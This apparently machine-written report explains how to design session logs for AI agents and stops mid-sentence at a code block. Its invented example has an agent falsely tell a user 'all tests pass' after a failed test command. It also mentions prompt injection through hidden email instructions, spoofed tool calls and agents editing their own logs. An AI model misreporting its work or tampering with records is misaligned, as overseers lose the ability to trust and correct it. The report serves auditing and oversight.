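# Session logs of AI systems: how to build them, how a machine can keep its own, and what they prove

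## What a session log is and who writes it

A session log is a record of what an AI system took in and put out during one stretch of work. People keep these logs to find out later what the system did, perhaps to fix a fault or investigate an accident. The need has grown with agents, which are language models that can search files, change databases, send email and make purchases as well as write text. A chatbot's wrong answer is visible in its reply, but an agent can delete a thousand rows from a database and then describe the deletion inaccurately, and a person who reads only the description has no way to notice.

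An agent runs on two pieces of software, the model and the harness. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The harness, which many authors call scaffolding, feeds text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. A session is one continuous run of the model on a conversation or task, from its first input to its end. An event is a single step that the software records, such as a message, a model call or an approval.

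### Where the idea comes from

Session logs of AI systems have two ancestors, the audit log and the flight recorder. Operating systems and databases kept audit logs of logins and changes for decades before language-model agents existed. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), aircraft designers added flight recorders to collect evidence of what the system did, and in what circumstances, for analysis after failures and near misses. Early recorders had to limit how much data they kept, and later ones still do. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) says a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and the equivalent in a car as little as 30 seconds, with new data overwriting the oldest.

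Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka applied the device to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that every robot or autonomous system continuously record its sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal status, and argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The standard covers sensors, actuators and control decisions.

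A language-model agent's inputs and outputs are easier to record than a robot's, but its internal state is harder to interpret. Almost everything the agent takes in or puts out is text that passes through the harness, so a nearly complete record is easy to keep. For a robot, "internal status" meant something definite, such as a joint position or a rule that the control program had selected. The internal state of a language model is a very large set of numbers with no such labels, and an investigator who had them all would still have to work out what they meant.

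Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, applied the idea to present-day agents. They proposed activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. They noted that such logs were already common practice in many other domains. They wanted to learn where, why, how and by whom people use agents, and distinguished this from explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output. This aim was more modest than the one of 2017. By 2026 the aims had grown again. An exchange on AI safety that Singapore convened in May of that year led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should also log the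 agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Checking that reasoning was logged is much easier than establishing that it records how the agent decided.

### One session from start to finish

The rest of this report uses the following invented session as an example. At 09:00 UTC a user asks an agent to remove the duplicate rows from a customer table and run the tests.

The harness sends the model much more than what the user typed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user's message comes after general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions and a note on the working directory. All of these can affect the output, so a log that starts with the user's message is incomplete.

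In the invented session, the model first outputs a request to run a query that counts duplicates. A request for the harness to run a command, query or other action outside the model is called a tool call. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments; other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. Here the harness runs the query, the database returns 1,204, and the harness calls the model again with that number added. The model then requests a deletion, and the database returns a count of 1,204 deleted rows. On the third call, the model requests the test command, which fails to start, and the harness passes back the error. The fourth output contains no tool call, only a message to the user: "1,204 duplicates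 removed, all tests pass."

A message without a tool call ends the loop and returns control to the user. The session took four model calls and three tool calls, and half of its final sentence is false. The tests never ran, so nobody knows what state the deletion left the software in.

Each of the four model calls received the whole conversation up to that point. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If the invented harness works the same way, the error message was part of the input from which the model produced "all tests pass". A reviewer with a saved copy of that input can therefore rule out one innocent explanation, that the harness dropped the error message before it reached the model.

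A harness can send the whole conversation with each call only while it fits in the context window, the amount of text, input and output together, that a model can take into account in one call. Developers measure the window in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists context windows of up to a million tokens, depending on the model, and warns that accuracy declines as the window fills. The invented session would occupy a tiny part of such a window, but a session with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary that the model works from afterwards. Anyone who saved only the latest prompt has then lost the original wording.

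A session's transcript is its full text in order, including inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning. A harness on a customer's computer can save every byte it sends and receives and still lack some of the text that the model processed or produced. Codex, for example, sends the pieces of a prompt to an OpenAI server, which assembles them and adds its own system message. The server returns the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt. The company that runs the model may have kept the rest.

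### Three writers

The harness, the machine itself and the database can each leave a record of the invented session. The harness writes an external log, which does not rely on the model's account. The machine may write its own log for later sessions to read. Anthropic describes such an arrangement in an engineering post on long-running coding agents, where one session leaves structured files to carry context into the next. The database keeps a log as part of its normal operation, whether or not the client is an agent.

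| Step (invented session) | Harness log | Machine's own log | Database log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request, 09:00 UTC | Full text and time of arrival | A paraphrase | Nothing |
| Count of duplicates | The query and the result, 1,204 | "Found 1,204 duplicates" | The query, if the database logs reads |
| Deletion | The statement and the returned count, 1,204 | "Removed 1,204 duplicates" | The statement, the account, the time and the count |
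| Test command | The command and the error at start | "All tests pass" | Nothing |
| Final message | Full text | Much the same words | Nothing |

The database column assumes that an administrator has switched on the logging of statements, which many databases leave off by default.

All three columns give 1,204, but only the database's figure is an original observation. The harness copied it from the database's reply, and the model produced its sentence from the harness's copy, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent records would be. The test command never reached the database, so the harness log is the only record for checking the machine's claim about the tests. If the command had started, the test software would probably have left a report file that a reviewer could also check.

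Chan and colleagues distinguish between logs kept by the deployer, who operates the agent and serves it to users, and logs kept by the provider of a tool that the agent calls. They suggest that deployer logs are more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and tool provider logs for understanding the tool's own impacts. The provider sees only the requests that reach its service. In the invented session, a database administrator could establish that 1,204 rows were deleted, but not whether anyone had asked for the deletion.

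The division between harness and outside system is less clear when the model's developer runs the tools. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers and sends the customer's harness blocks of data listing what ran and what came back. The harness's record of the action is then second-hand, since it comes from Anthropic, but it is still independent of what the model wrote.

These logs are all separate from the table. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent tells a user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The harness log and the table can also disagree. Databases group changes into transactions and undo any transaction that isn't committed, or made permanent. If the connection had dropped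 after the reply "1,204 rows" but before the commit, the harness log would still contain that reply, but the database would have restored every row. In the invented session the deletion did commit, but confirming that requires checking the database's records or the table itself.

### Five questions

People consult a log to answer five questions: whether something happened, what exactly was said or done, in what order, who or what did it, and why. Some are much harder to answer than others, and the later sections test how far a reader can answer each from a log.

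It is easier to show from logs that something happened than that it didn't. The deletion left traces in two logs that the model did not write. But suppose company policy required a person to approve any deletion, and the harness log contains no approval. Either nobody approved it, or somebody did and the harness had no way to record approvals. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this ambiguity in their own measure of how much of a run a log covers, and suggest that resolving it may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

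A log can record that an action happened without recording its content. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but not the query's arguments or the returned data; in their terms, the action is covered but not recoverable. In the invented session, a reader needs the text of the deletion statement to check whether the first half of the final message is true. If the statement treated any two rows with the same email address as duplicates, some of the 1,204 deleted rows may have belonged to different customers who share an address. A log entry reading "deletion, 1,204 rows" would not show which rule the agent applied.

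The order of events matters because it can change what they mean. A test that passed before the deletion would have been no evidence about the table afterwards. A single harness can number its own events, but placing them in order with the database's entries means trusting both systems' clocks.

The question of who performed an action often has several correct answers. The user asked for it, the model produced the request, the harness executed it, and the database entry records the account the harness logged in with. If a nightly script and two other agents also use that account, the database log doesn't show which of them acted. Nian and colleagues treat responsibility as a chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service, and a log that records only the last link leaves out the rest.

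Their list of questions for an auditor partly overlaps with this one. They want an audit to end in a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what guarantees the integrity of the record. Somebody has to judge compliance using the log, and judge the integrity of the log itself. The verdict leaves out why the agent acted as it did, because the framework covers actions that bear on policy and not the model's internal states. That seems sensible for an auditor, who can find that an agent broke a rule without knowing what inside the model led to it. But a developer who has to stop it from happening again needs some answer.

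Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort an agent's errors by the function that failed (observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution). They note that these labels describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. At least three of the four fit the false report in the invented session. The error message may have had no influence on the final output, the model may have processed "failed to start" as "no failures", or it may have registered the failure correctly and still produced a success message. The harness log could be identical in all three cases. Recorded reasoning, if there is any, might favour one of them, but Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

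## Choosing what to record and where to record it

The builder of a log has to choose its fields before anyone knows which session will go wrong. Listing the questions a reviewer may ask, and checking that the record would have enough information to answer each one, is safer than keeping whatever the software already prints.

Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can prevent a log from establishing whether an agent followed a policy. They consider policies that a program can check against a log, such as a rule that a person must approve every deletion. The check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. If a field the check needs is absent from every recorded step that could have supplied it, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions.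 For example, if a harness has no approval field, a reviewer can't tell whether any deletion broke the rule, even if the log records every other detail of ten thousand deletions.

### The fields of an event

Every event needs its own identifier, the identifier of its session and the identifier of the event that caused it. When one agent starts another, the second session also needs a pointer to the first. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a session-log format in which this pointer is optional. Without it, a reviewer who finds a deletion in a sub-agent's session may be unable to trace it to the person who asked for the work.

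A tool call is easier to follow when it is logged as two events, one for its start and one for its end. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, describes a log that does this and joins the two events with a shared call identifier. If a start has no matching end, the operation may have run even though no result came back.

Recording identity takes several fields. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system must establish which credential an action presents, whose authority it uses, for what task and through which chain of delegation. For each action, the harness should record at least the agent that requested it, the account that carried it out and the person who authorised the task. Existing systems often fall short. *Engaged AI Governance*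 (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 person-hours installing Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing model calls. Its log identified the customer organisation but not the individual user, and fixing this would have meant changing how users log in, which might have raised privacy objections. In GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the default author of an agent's events is a service account, and the name of the human who started the session is in a separate details field.

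A provider can serve different versions of a model under one name, so Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model the provider used. Both fields are optional, presumably because a harness can't always find out this information, but a change in behaviour is hard to explain from a log with neither. Ezell and colleagues also ask for settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

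The log also needs to record refusals, errors and retries, whether a refusal came from the model, a policy check or a person. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy.

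The following record covers the deletion in the invented session, the fifth of its eight events:

```json
{
  "session_id": "s-0417",
  "parent_session_id": null,
  "event_id": 5,
  "parent_event_id": 4,
  "event_type": "tool_call",
  "started_at": "2026-10-05T09:00:21Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-10-05T09:00:23Z",
  "requested_by": "agent:table-assistant",
  "authorising_user": "user:214",
  "executed_as": "db-account:agent_rw",
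  "deployment_id": "d-31",
  "harness_version": "4.2.0",
  "model_requested": "example-model",
  "model_used": "example-model-2026-08-14",
  "settings": {"temperature": 1.0},
  "model_input": "store/s-0417/input-4",
  "model_output": "store/s-0417/output-4",
  "tool": "run_sql",
  "arguments": "DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT MIN(id) FROM customers GROUP BY email)",
  "approval": "none_requested",
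  "refusal": null,
  "result": "1204 rows deleted",
  "error": null
}
```

The arguments show that the agent treated rows with the same email address as duplicates. The statement keeps the lowest-numbered row for each address and deletes the others. SQL, the language of the statement, also groups together all rows that have no email address, so if the table held any, the agent deleted all but one of them.

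The approval field contains "none_requested" because a blank could mean either that no approval was requested or that one wasn't recorded. The model's input and output are stored separately because they are long and may contain personal data. A production record would add a sequence number to establish its order and a hash to reveal later changes.

### The whole input

A log of the user's prompt and the answer omits the instructions and tool definitions that a harness such as Codex adds, and some harnesses add stored memories too. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out how agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, prepare the model's input. The harness builds a system prompt

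p = f(I, M, T, S, C)

where I is the agent's configured identity, M the stored memories that the harness retrieves for this request, T the descriptions of the tools, S the descriptions of skills (written instructions for doing a task with those tools) and C the context of the session. The user's message comes on top of this. In their example a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet and doesn't name a place, because the location comes from memory. Had the agent fetched the forecast for the wrong city, a log of prompt and answer would contain a reasonable request and a wrong spreadsheet. The reviewer would need M to discover that the stored address was out of date.

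Retrieved documents can do more damage than supplying a stale address. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the model to reveal private data. They couldn't determine from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. To investigate further, someone would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, none of which appear in a log of what the user typed.

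The operator's instructions also change. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, a modified system prompt led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone with only the users' prompts and Grok's answers would have seen when the odd behaviour began, but would have had to guess why.

Saving the whole input at every model call stores the same text many times, because each input repeats the one before. If each of 200 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the last input is 400,000 tokens long, but all the inputs together come to about 40 million. A harness can instead store each message once and record, for each call, the ordered list of messages that made up its input. The text then takes 400,000 tokens of storage, plus the lists. When compaction replaces messages with a summary, the harness has to store the summary as a new message, keep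 the originals and note which call first used the summary. Without the originals, nobody could check whether the summary had dropped a line such as "test command failed to start".

### Five places to capture events

The log's designer also has to decide where to collect it. Each place misses something, and the agent can tamper with some of them.

| Capture point | Captures | Misses | Can the agent write to it? |
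|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own environment, where its commands run | Commands, changed files, programs started by other programs | The model's input, approvals, events on other machines | Usually yes |
| Harness | The prompt as sent, the output, tool calls, results, approvals | Text that the provider adds or withholds; side effects of a command | Yes, if its tools run under the same account |
| Network gateway | Model requests and replies that pass through it | Local commands, traffic that takes another route | No, unless it holds credentials for the gateway |
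| Model provider | The exact text the model processed, its full reasoning, the version used | What the customer's harness did with a tool call | No, in the ordinary case |
| Destination system | The operation as carried out, the account, the result | The request behind it, events elsewhere | Only if its account has rights over the log |

It is worth running a recorder in the agent's environment, even though that is the least trustworthy place for one. A harness records that the model ran a test script, but if the script deletes a folder, only a recorder on that machine or a later check of the disk will show it. The recorder should send each entry to another machine immediately, using a credential that can add entries but not remove them.

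Harness logs are often less protected than their owners assume. Pirch and colleagues studied four widely used OpenClaw-style agents and found that all four enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. If such a harness keeps its log in an ordinary file, an agent that gets past the rules can probably edit it. To prevent this, Kainan and Hershman put the log store and the key that signs the evidence where the agent's tools cannot reach them, and they do not treat a transcript the agent can rewrite as trusted input.

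An agent can put false statements into the text that the harness saves even when the log is write-protected. Reviewers of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found spoofed tool calls in some transcripts. The harness should therefore record a tool-call event only when it has run a tool, even if the model's output contains text that looks like a call.

A network gateway is a server that forwards traffic between the harness and the provider. It suits a company that buys a closed harness because, as Kainan and Hershman note, a recorder on the network path doesn't depend on the harness to emit events. If each model call resends the conversation, the gateway also captures tool results, but only as the harness reported them. If the session crashes before the next model call, the last tool result never reaches the gateway.

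Kainan and Hershman draw a general rule from these blind spots: when a session never reaches the recorder, its "absence is not a pass". In their design for software development, a checkpoint outside the agent blocks any code change that arrives without a valid record of the sessions behind it. They work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and their paper describes the components but reports no results from operation. The rule still seems sound, because it stops the work as soon as a log is missing instead of leaving a reviewer to discover the gap months later.

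For most organisations, the harness and the destination system are the two places to start recording. The harness has the content and the approvals, while the destination supplies a check that doesn't depend on the harness. Delay is a weak objection to recording every tool call. Nian and colleagues tested their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies a policy and writes a signed record of the arguments, the output and the decision. They report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. No independent team has confirmed the figure, but a delay ten times as long would still be small.

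### Full content, metadata and samples

Metadata are facts about an event, such as its time, type and status, without the text. They take little space to store and expose less private information than the full text. Microsoft's agent log mixes full content and metadata. Its tool events include the arguments and the result, but for a model call the documentation lists only the agent, the model, a conversation identifier and token counts. The example call has 29,828 tokens of input and 871 of output. A reviewer might rebuild part of that input from the tool results, but couldn't use these fields to recover the instructions or memories that came with it.

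GitLab keeps only metadata (status, timing, and model and tool names) for some kinds of session, not prompts, responses or tool content. Such a log of the invented session would contain two successful database calls and a failed test command, which is enough to disprove "all tests pass". But a reader couldn't tell which call counted rows and which deleted them, let alone that the agent had matched customers by email address.

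In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) suggest a compromise in which the widely readable log holds hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to a fuller log under stricter access. Ezell and colleagues similarly let incident reports leave out sensitive text but say the developer's own files should by default contain complete inputs and outputs. Both arrangements require somebody to keep the full text. A hash can confirm that a saved copy matches the original, but the text can't be recovered from the hash.

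Sampling saves money by discarding whole sessions. An engineer can estimate how often tool calls fail from a random 10% of sessions. But if an investigator needs a particular session, there is a 90% chance that it was discarded, and if an incident ran across three sessions sampled independently, the chance of having all three is one in a thousand. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, counts a log that relies on sampling alone as deficient.

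Keeping every session that contains an error is better than keeping a random few, but it catches only the failures that software can recognise. The invented session would have been kept because its test command failed. If the tests had run and passed, the harness would have discarded the only full record of the faulty deletion. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent has access to a user's accounts or helps with financial decisions. An operator can apply that criterion before the session starts.

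A provider may return only a summary of the model's reasoning. The harness should label it as a summary, keep any accompanying encrypted block in case the provider later agrees to decrypt it, and record the number of reasoning tokens. A reader who sees two sentences beside a count of 6,000 tokens can then tell that nearly all of the reasoning is missing. Kainan and Hershman write that a modern harness records the chain of thought in full, and their format has an event type for it. If the provider sends only summaries, that event would contain the provider's paraphrase labeled as the model's reasoning.

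### Three lists of what to keep

Ezell et al., Nian et al. and Ojewale et al. each set out what an operator should record. Their recommendations overlap on timestamps, identifiers and versions, but differ elsewhere because they want the records for different purposes.

Ezell's group wants to find causes. For the invented deletion, an investigator following their list would ask how the agent obtained its database account. The investigator would also request the model's reasoning, the state of the customer table before, during and after the call, and the logs of every other component, including filters and the code that parses the model's output. The list also covers documents that no session produces, such as a history of changes to the model and the harness.

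Nian's group wants to judge compliance. Their framework would require a record of the approval, any earlier blocked attempts and the chain of delegation, but not the reasoning. They also propose an "Auditability Card" of six questions for anyone who publishes an agent. Five are about the actions, phases, policies, responsibility and integrity that the record covers, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing.

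Ojewale and colleagues want to establish which version of a system was live and who allowed it. In their main example, an imaginary bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, the prompt templates, the stage of the rollout and the approvals in force that day. In practice, these are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The researchers therefore record human decisions as events too. Each approval, waiver of a control or formal statement about the data gets an entry with its owner, reasons and limits. For the invented session, the relevant entry might be a manager's decision, made weeks earlier and absent from any transcript, to let the agent write to the live customer table without review.

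Nian and colleagues object that this scheme covers a model's life from training to monitoring but leaves out sub-agents, retries and tool calls with side effects. The objection is largely fair. The scheme does have events for individual requests, but the sample software stores hashes of the request and response, with an optional short preview. The two approaches work together well enough if each session record includes the identifier of the deployment the session ran under, as in the `deployment_id` field in the example above.

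The evidence for all three lists is thin. Ezell's group tried theirs on EchoLeak using public sources, Ojewale's group built a demonstration library and revisited their own scenarios, and Nian's group acknowledges that they have not fully audited any deployed system. A builder can use the lists as informed checklists, but nobody has yet shown that satisfying one of them makes a log sufficient.

### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

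OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records that software emits as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a pointer to the operation that started it. A set of linked spans forms a trace. The project has been developing naming conventions for generative AI, covering things like the model, the token counts and the arguments of a tool call, so that a company can read logs from several harnesses with the same software.

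According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development and had made no official release from that repository by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists a release of the conventions that replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reworked the format of the chat history, and a later one that added reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* said that tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default. Two products can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names for the provider field, so a log should include the version it follows.

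A logging tool records the text of messages only if its operator switches this on. By default, it records token counts and timings. OpenTelemetry's registry of field names contains a good example of a full input, in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a lookup, and the weather tool's answer, "rainy, 57°F", carries the same identifier as the request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also offered an optional event that stores inputs and outputs apart from the traces, which helps when fewer people should read the text than the timings.

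TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions have fields for a tool's input and output but none for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it, a gap that matters more for accountability. The vocabulary suits a developer looking for a fault. Anyone who needs to check authority has to add fields, as the example record does with `approval` and `authorising_user`, and can't expect other companies' software to recognise them.

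### Gaps in two real designs

GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, has a beta feature that reports what its agents did, with a chronological list of events for each session. Storage is off by default, and an owner or security manager has to switch it on for a group or project. Companies that run their own gateway must also configure it to forward events, or none will appear. An empty report can therefore mean that no agent ran, that nobody enabled storage, or that the gateway didn't forward events. GitLab documents all of this. Live streaming continues when storage is off, so a customer may have a copy elsewhere.

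To resolve the ambiguity, a reviewer has to know what the logging settings were at the time. Ojewale and colleagues ask for the trail to include the logging policy. In practice, the system should record every change to a logging setting and confirm at regular intervals, with a logged event, that recording is on.

The second gap didn't depend on a setting. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without the access being recorded in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault but, by Korman's account, decided not to publish a vulnerability notice or tell its customers. A customer who had already searched the log to see who had read a confidential file could have reached the wrong conclusion, and would have had no reason to search again.

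Cases like this make coverage hard to measure. Nian and colleagues define an action coverage rate as the number of relevant actions recorded divided by the number that occurred. The log gives only the first number. An operator can estimate the second by counting the agent's operations in the destination system's log, or can carry out a known set of actions and check which ones were recorded. If 200 test actions leave 194 entries, the rate is 97%, but the six missing entries deserve more attention than the percentage, because those actions may all have taken one route that the log never records. Such a test finds gaps only on routes that someone thought to try.

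### What event logs miss about people

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of high-risk work shared by people and AI systems can cover every software event and still leave out what the people did. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight in name only, which a list of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors doesn't capture. It proposes that logs also record transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, when a person checked the work, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, signs of shared understanding, and who owned the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

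The paper interprets the AI Act's duty to keep logs as including these requirements. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may meet part of that duty and still be useless for showing that effective human oversight was possible. The practical case for the requirements doesn't depend on which reading of the law prevails.

Suppose the invented harness had asked the user, "Remove 1,204 duplicates?", and the user had clicked yes. The log would contain an approval, and a program checking the company's rule would report compliance, even though the user had not seen that the agent would count any two customers with the same email address as one. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for human reviewers, but it holds a login or an email address, so it would not show what the user saw. The approval event needs to record the exact text on the screen,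 the choices offered and the time between display and click.

A harness can record all of those directly, but the proposed labels require a judgement about whether an exchange was an attempt at repair, or whether the system overstepped its declared role. If software makes that judgement during the session, the log mixes interpretation with observation. It seems better to save the raw exchange and let reviewers add the labels afterwards, so that a second reviewer can read the same text and disagree.

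## Fixing the order of events and detecting alteration

The record of the invented deletion has a start time of 09:00:21 and an end time of 09:00:23. Both times come from the harness's machine, so a reader can usually compare them. But the database has its own clock, which may differ from the harness's by more than the time between the events being compared. The reader also cannot tell whether somebody edited the entry after the session ended.

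### Clocks and counters

A computer's wall clock gives the date and time of day, which a reader needs to match a log against an email or a phone call. But an administrator or a correction program can set it backwards. If the harness's machine had put its clock back by three seconds during the deletion, the record would show the operation ending a second before it began. A monotonic clock only counts upwards, usually from the moment the machine started. It is the right source for durations, but its readings can't be compared with those from another machine or from after a restart. A log entry should therefore include a wall-clock time, in UTC and with milliseconds, and a duration from the monotonic clock.

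Two clocks that agree today will drift apart. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) puts the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at about one part in a million, or 86 milliseconds a day. At that rate, two clocks drifting in opposite directions would be 800 milliseconds apart in under five days. Machines correct for this by requesting the time from a server and measuring how long the exchange takes. The calculation assumes that the request and the reply took equally long, so after a round trip of 40 milliseconds the estimate can still be wrong by up to 20 milliseconds in either direction. Logging each correction as an event lets a reader see when the clock jumped and by how much.

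Sequence numbers put log entries in order without relying on a clock. The recorder increases the number by one for each event it writes. This shows the order in which events were written, which isn't always the order in which they happened. If two tools finish almost together, the message from the first to finish may arrive second. A missing number also reveals a deleted entry, unless whoever deleted it renumbered the rest.

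The model can't supply any of these values because it has no clock. Any time it writes is either copied from its input or guessed. If the harness wrote "09:00" into the prompt at the start, the model may still write 09:00 an hour later. A tool call that took two seconds and one that took two days look the same in the conversation unless the harness adds the times. The recorder therefore has to timestamp each event as it passes, because nobody can reliably add the timestamps later. The reviewers of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face faced this difficulty because they lacked timestamps for individual actions.

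### A result that seems to precede its call

Suppose a harness calls a tool on a server whose clock is 800 milliseconds behind. The server returns its result 200 milliseconds after the call, and the harness receives it 20 milliseconds later.

| Event | Time by the harness's clock | Stamp in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Harness sends the call | 12:00:00.900 | 12:00:00.900 |
| Server returns the result | 12:00:01.100 | 12:00:00.300 |
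| Harness receives the result | 12:00:01.120 | 12:00:01.120 |

If the two logs are merged and sorted by timestamp, the call's result appears 600 milliseconds before the call itself. If the call had been a request to delete rows, a reviewer might conclude that something else had deleted them first.

Lamport's paper defines an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Write a → b for "a happened before b". Three rules generate the relation:

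1. If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

In the example, the call is sent before it arrives at the server (rule 2), and its arrival precedes the result (rule 1), so the call precedes the result (rule 3), whatever the timestamps. To apply these rules, a reader needs the parent identifier in each event, which links each result to its call. Software that merges logs should follow those identifiers first and use timestamps only to place events that no link connects.

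The links also limit how large the clock error can be. The server stamped its result 12:00:00.300, but by the harness's clock it produced that result between 12:00:00.900 and 12:00:01.120, so the server's clock was 600 to 820 milliseconds behind the harness's. A reviewer can apply that range to the server's other entries from the same few minutes. Further pairs of calls and results will usually narrow the range.

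If a builder controls both machines, the machines can also exchange counters. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a number that it raises between events and attaches to every message it sends. A process that receives a message must raise its own number above the attached one. If the harness sends the call at 7 and the server's counter stands at 3, the server records the arrival as 8 and the result as 9, and the harness records the receipt as 10. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, because an event numbered 5 on one machine may have no connection to an event numbered 9 on another. Most outside services won't accept a counter from a customer's harness, so in practice builders rely mostly on parent identifiers.

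Two events are concurrent, in Lamport's sense, if neither happened before the other. A system can put concurrent events into a single list by breaking ties arbitrarily, but different choices of clock give different lists, and the events themselves determine only the partial order. A log viewer that sorts all events into one list will therefore show some sequences that the evidence doesn't support.

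Messages sent outside the system cause a different error. Lamport imagines a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on another computer. The second request may get the lower number, since neither computer has a record of the call. The same thing happens when a user reads one agent's report and types an instruction to another agent. Pasting the identifier of the first event into the second request can fix this. Without it, anyone reading the log must rely on wall-clock time, which is good enough if the person took ten seconds to type and the clocks agree to within one second.

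### Parallel, resumed and forked sessions

A harness can run several sub-agents at once. Suppose a main agent starts one to clean the customer table and another to clean the orders table, and they delete rows at 14:00:05 and 14:00:06. The timestamps suggest an order, but the sub-agents exchanged no messages, so by the three rules the deletions are concurrent. If both tables belong to one database, its log can show which deletion came first, because the database commits changes in its own sequence.

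When the main agent reads both reports and acts on them, that action has two parents. The parent field in the earlier example record holds a single identifier, so it would have to become a list. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents can branch and merge. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sends the results of parallel calls through a single writer, which numbers each event and can tag a group of calls as concurrent. A reader can then distinguish events that the recorder merely wrote down one after the other from events that depended on each other.

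A session may also stop and resume. If the harness crashes after event 5 and restarts the next morning on another machine, the monotonic clock starts again from an unrelated value and any counter in memory is gone. The harness should read the last number from storage and record event 6 as a "resumed" entry with the name of the new machine. If an operation started before the crash and has no recorded end, whoever repeats it should first check at its destination whether it took effect.

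A fork occurs when a user goes back to an earlier point and continues differently. Event numbers then repeat across the two branches, so each branch needs its own session identifier and a pointer to the event where they split. Going back changes what the model receives, but it doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the session. If, in the invented session, the user had returned to the count of duplicates and told the agent to match customers by name instead, the new branch would contain no deletion, but the 1,204 rows would still be missing from the table.

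Resetting the environment returns the agent's files to a saved state while the conversation carries on, so earlier test results no longer apply to the files. The harness should log each reset with the identifier of the saved state. The log and its counter must be stored outside the environment, or a reset will erase recent entries and the counter will reuse their numbers.

### Building a hash chain

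Order is no use to a reader if someone can rewrite the entries. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It changes if the data changes, and nobody can feasibly find other data that matches it. A hash chain gives each entry a fingerprint that also covers everything before it:

```
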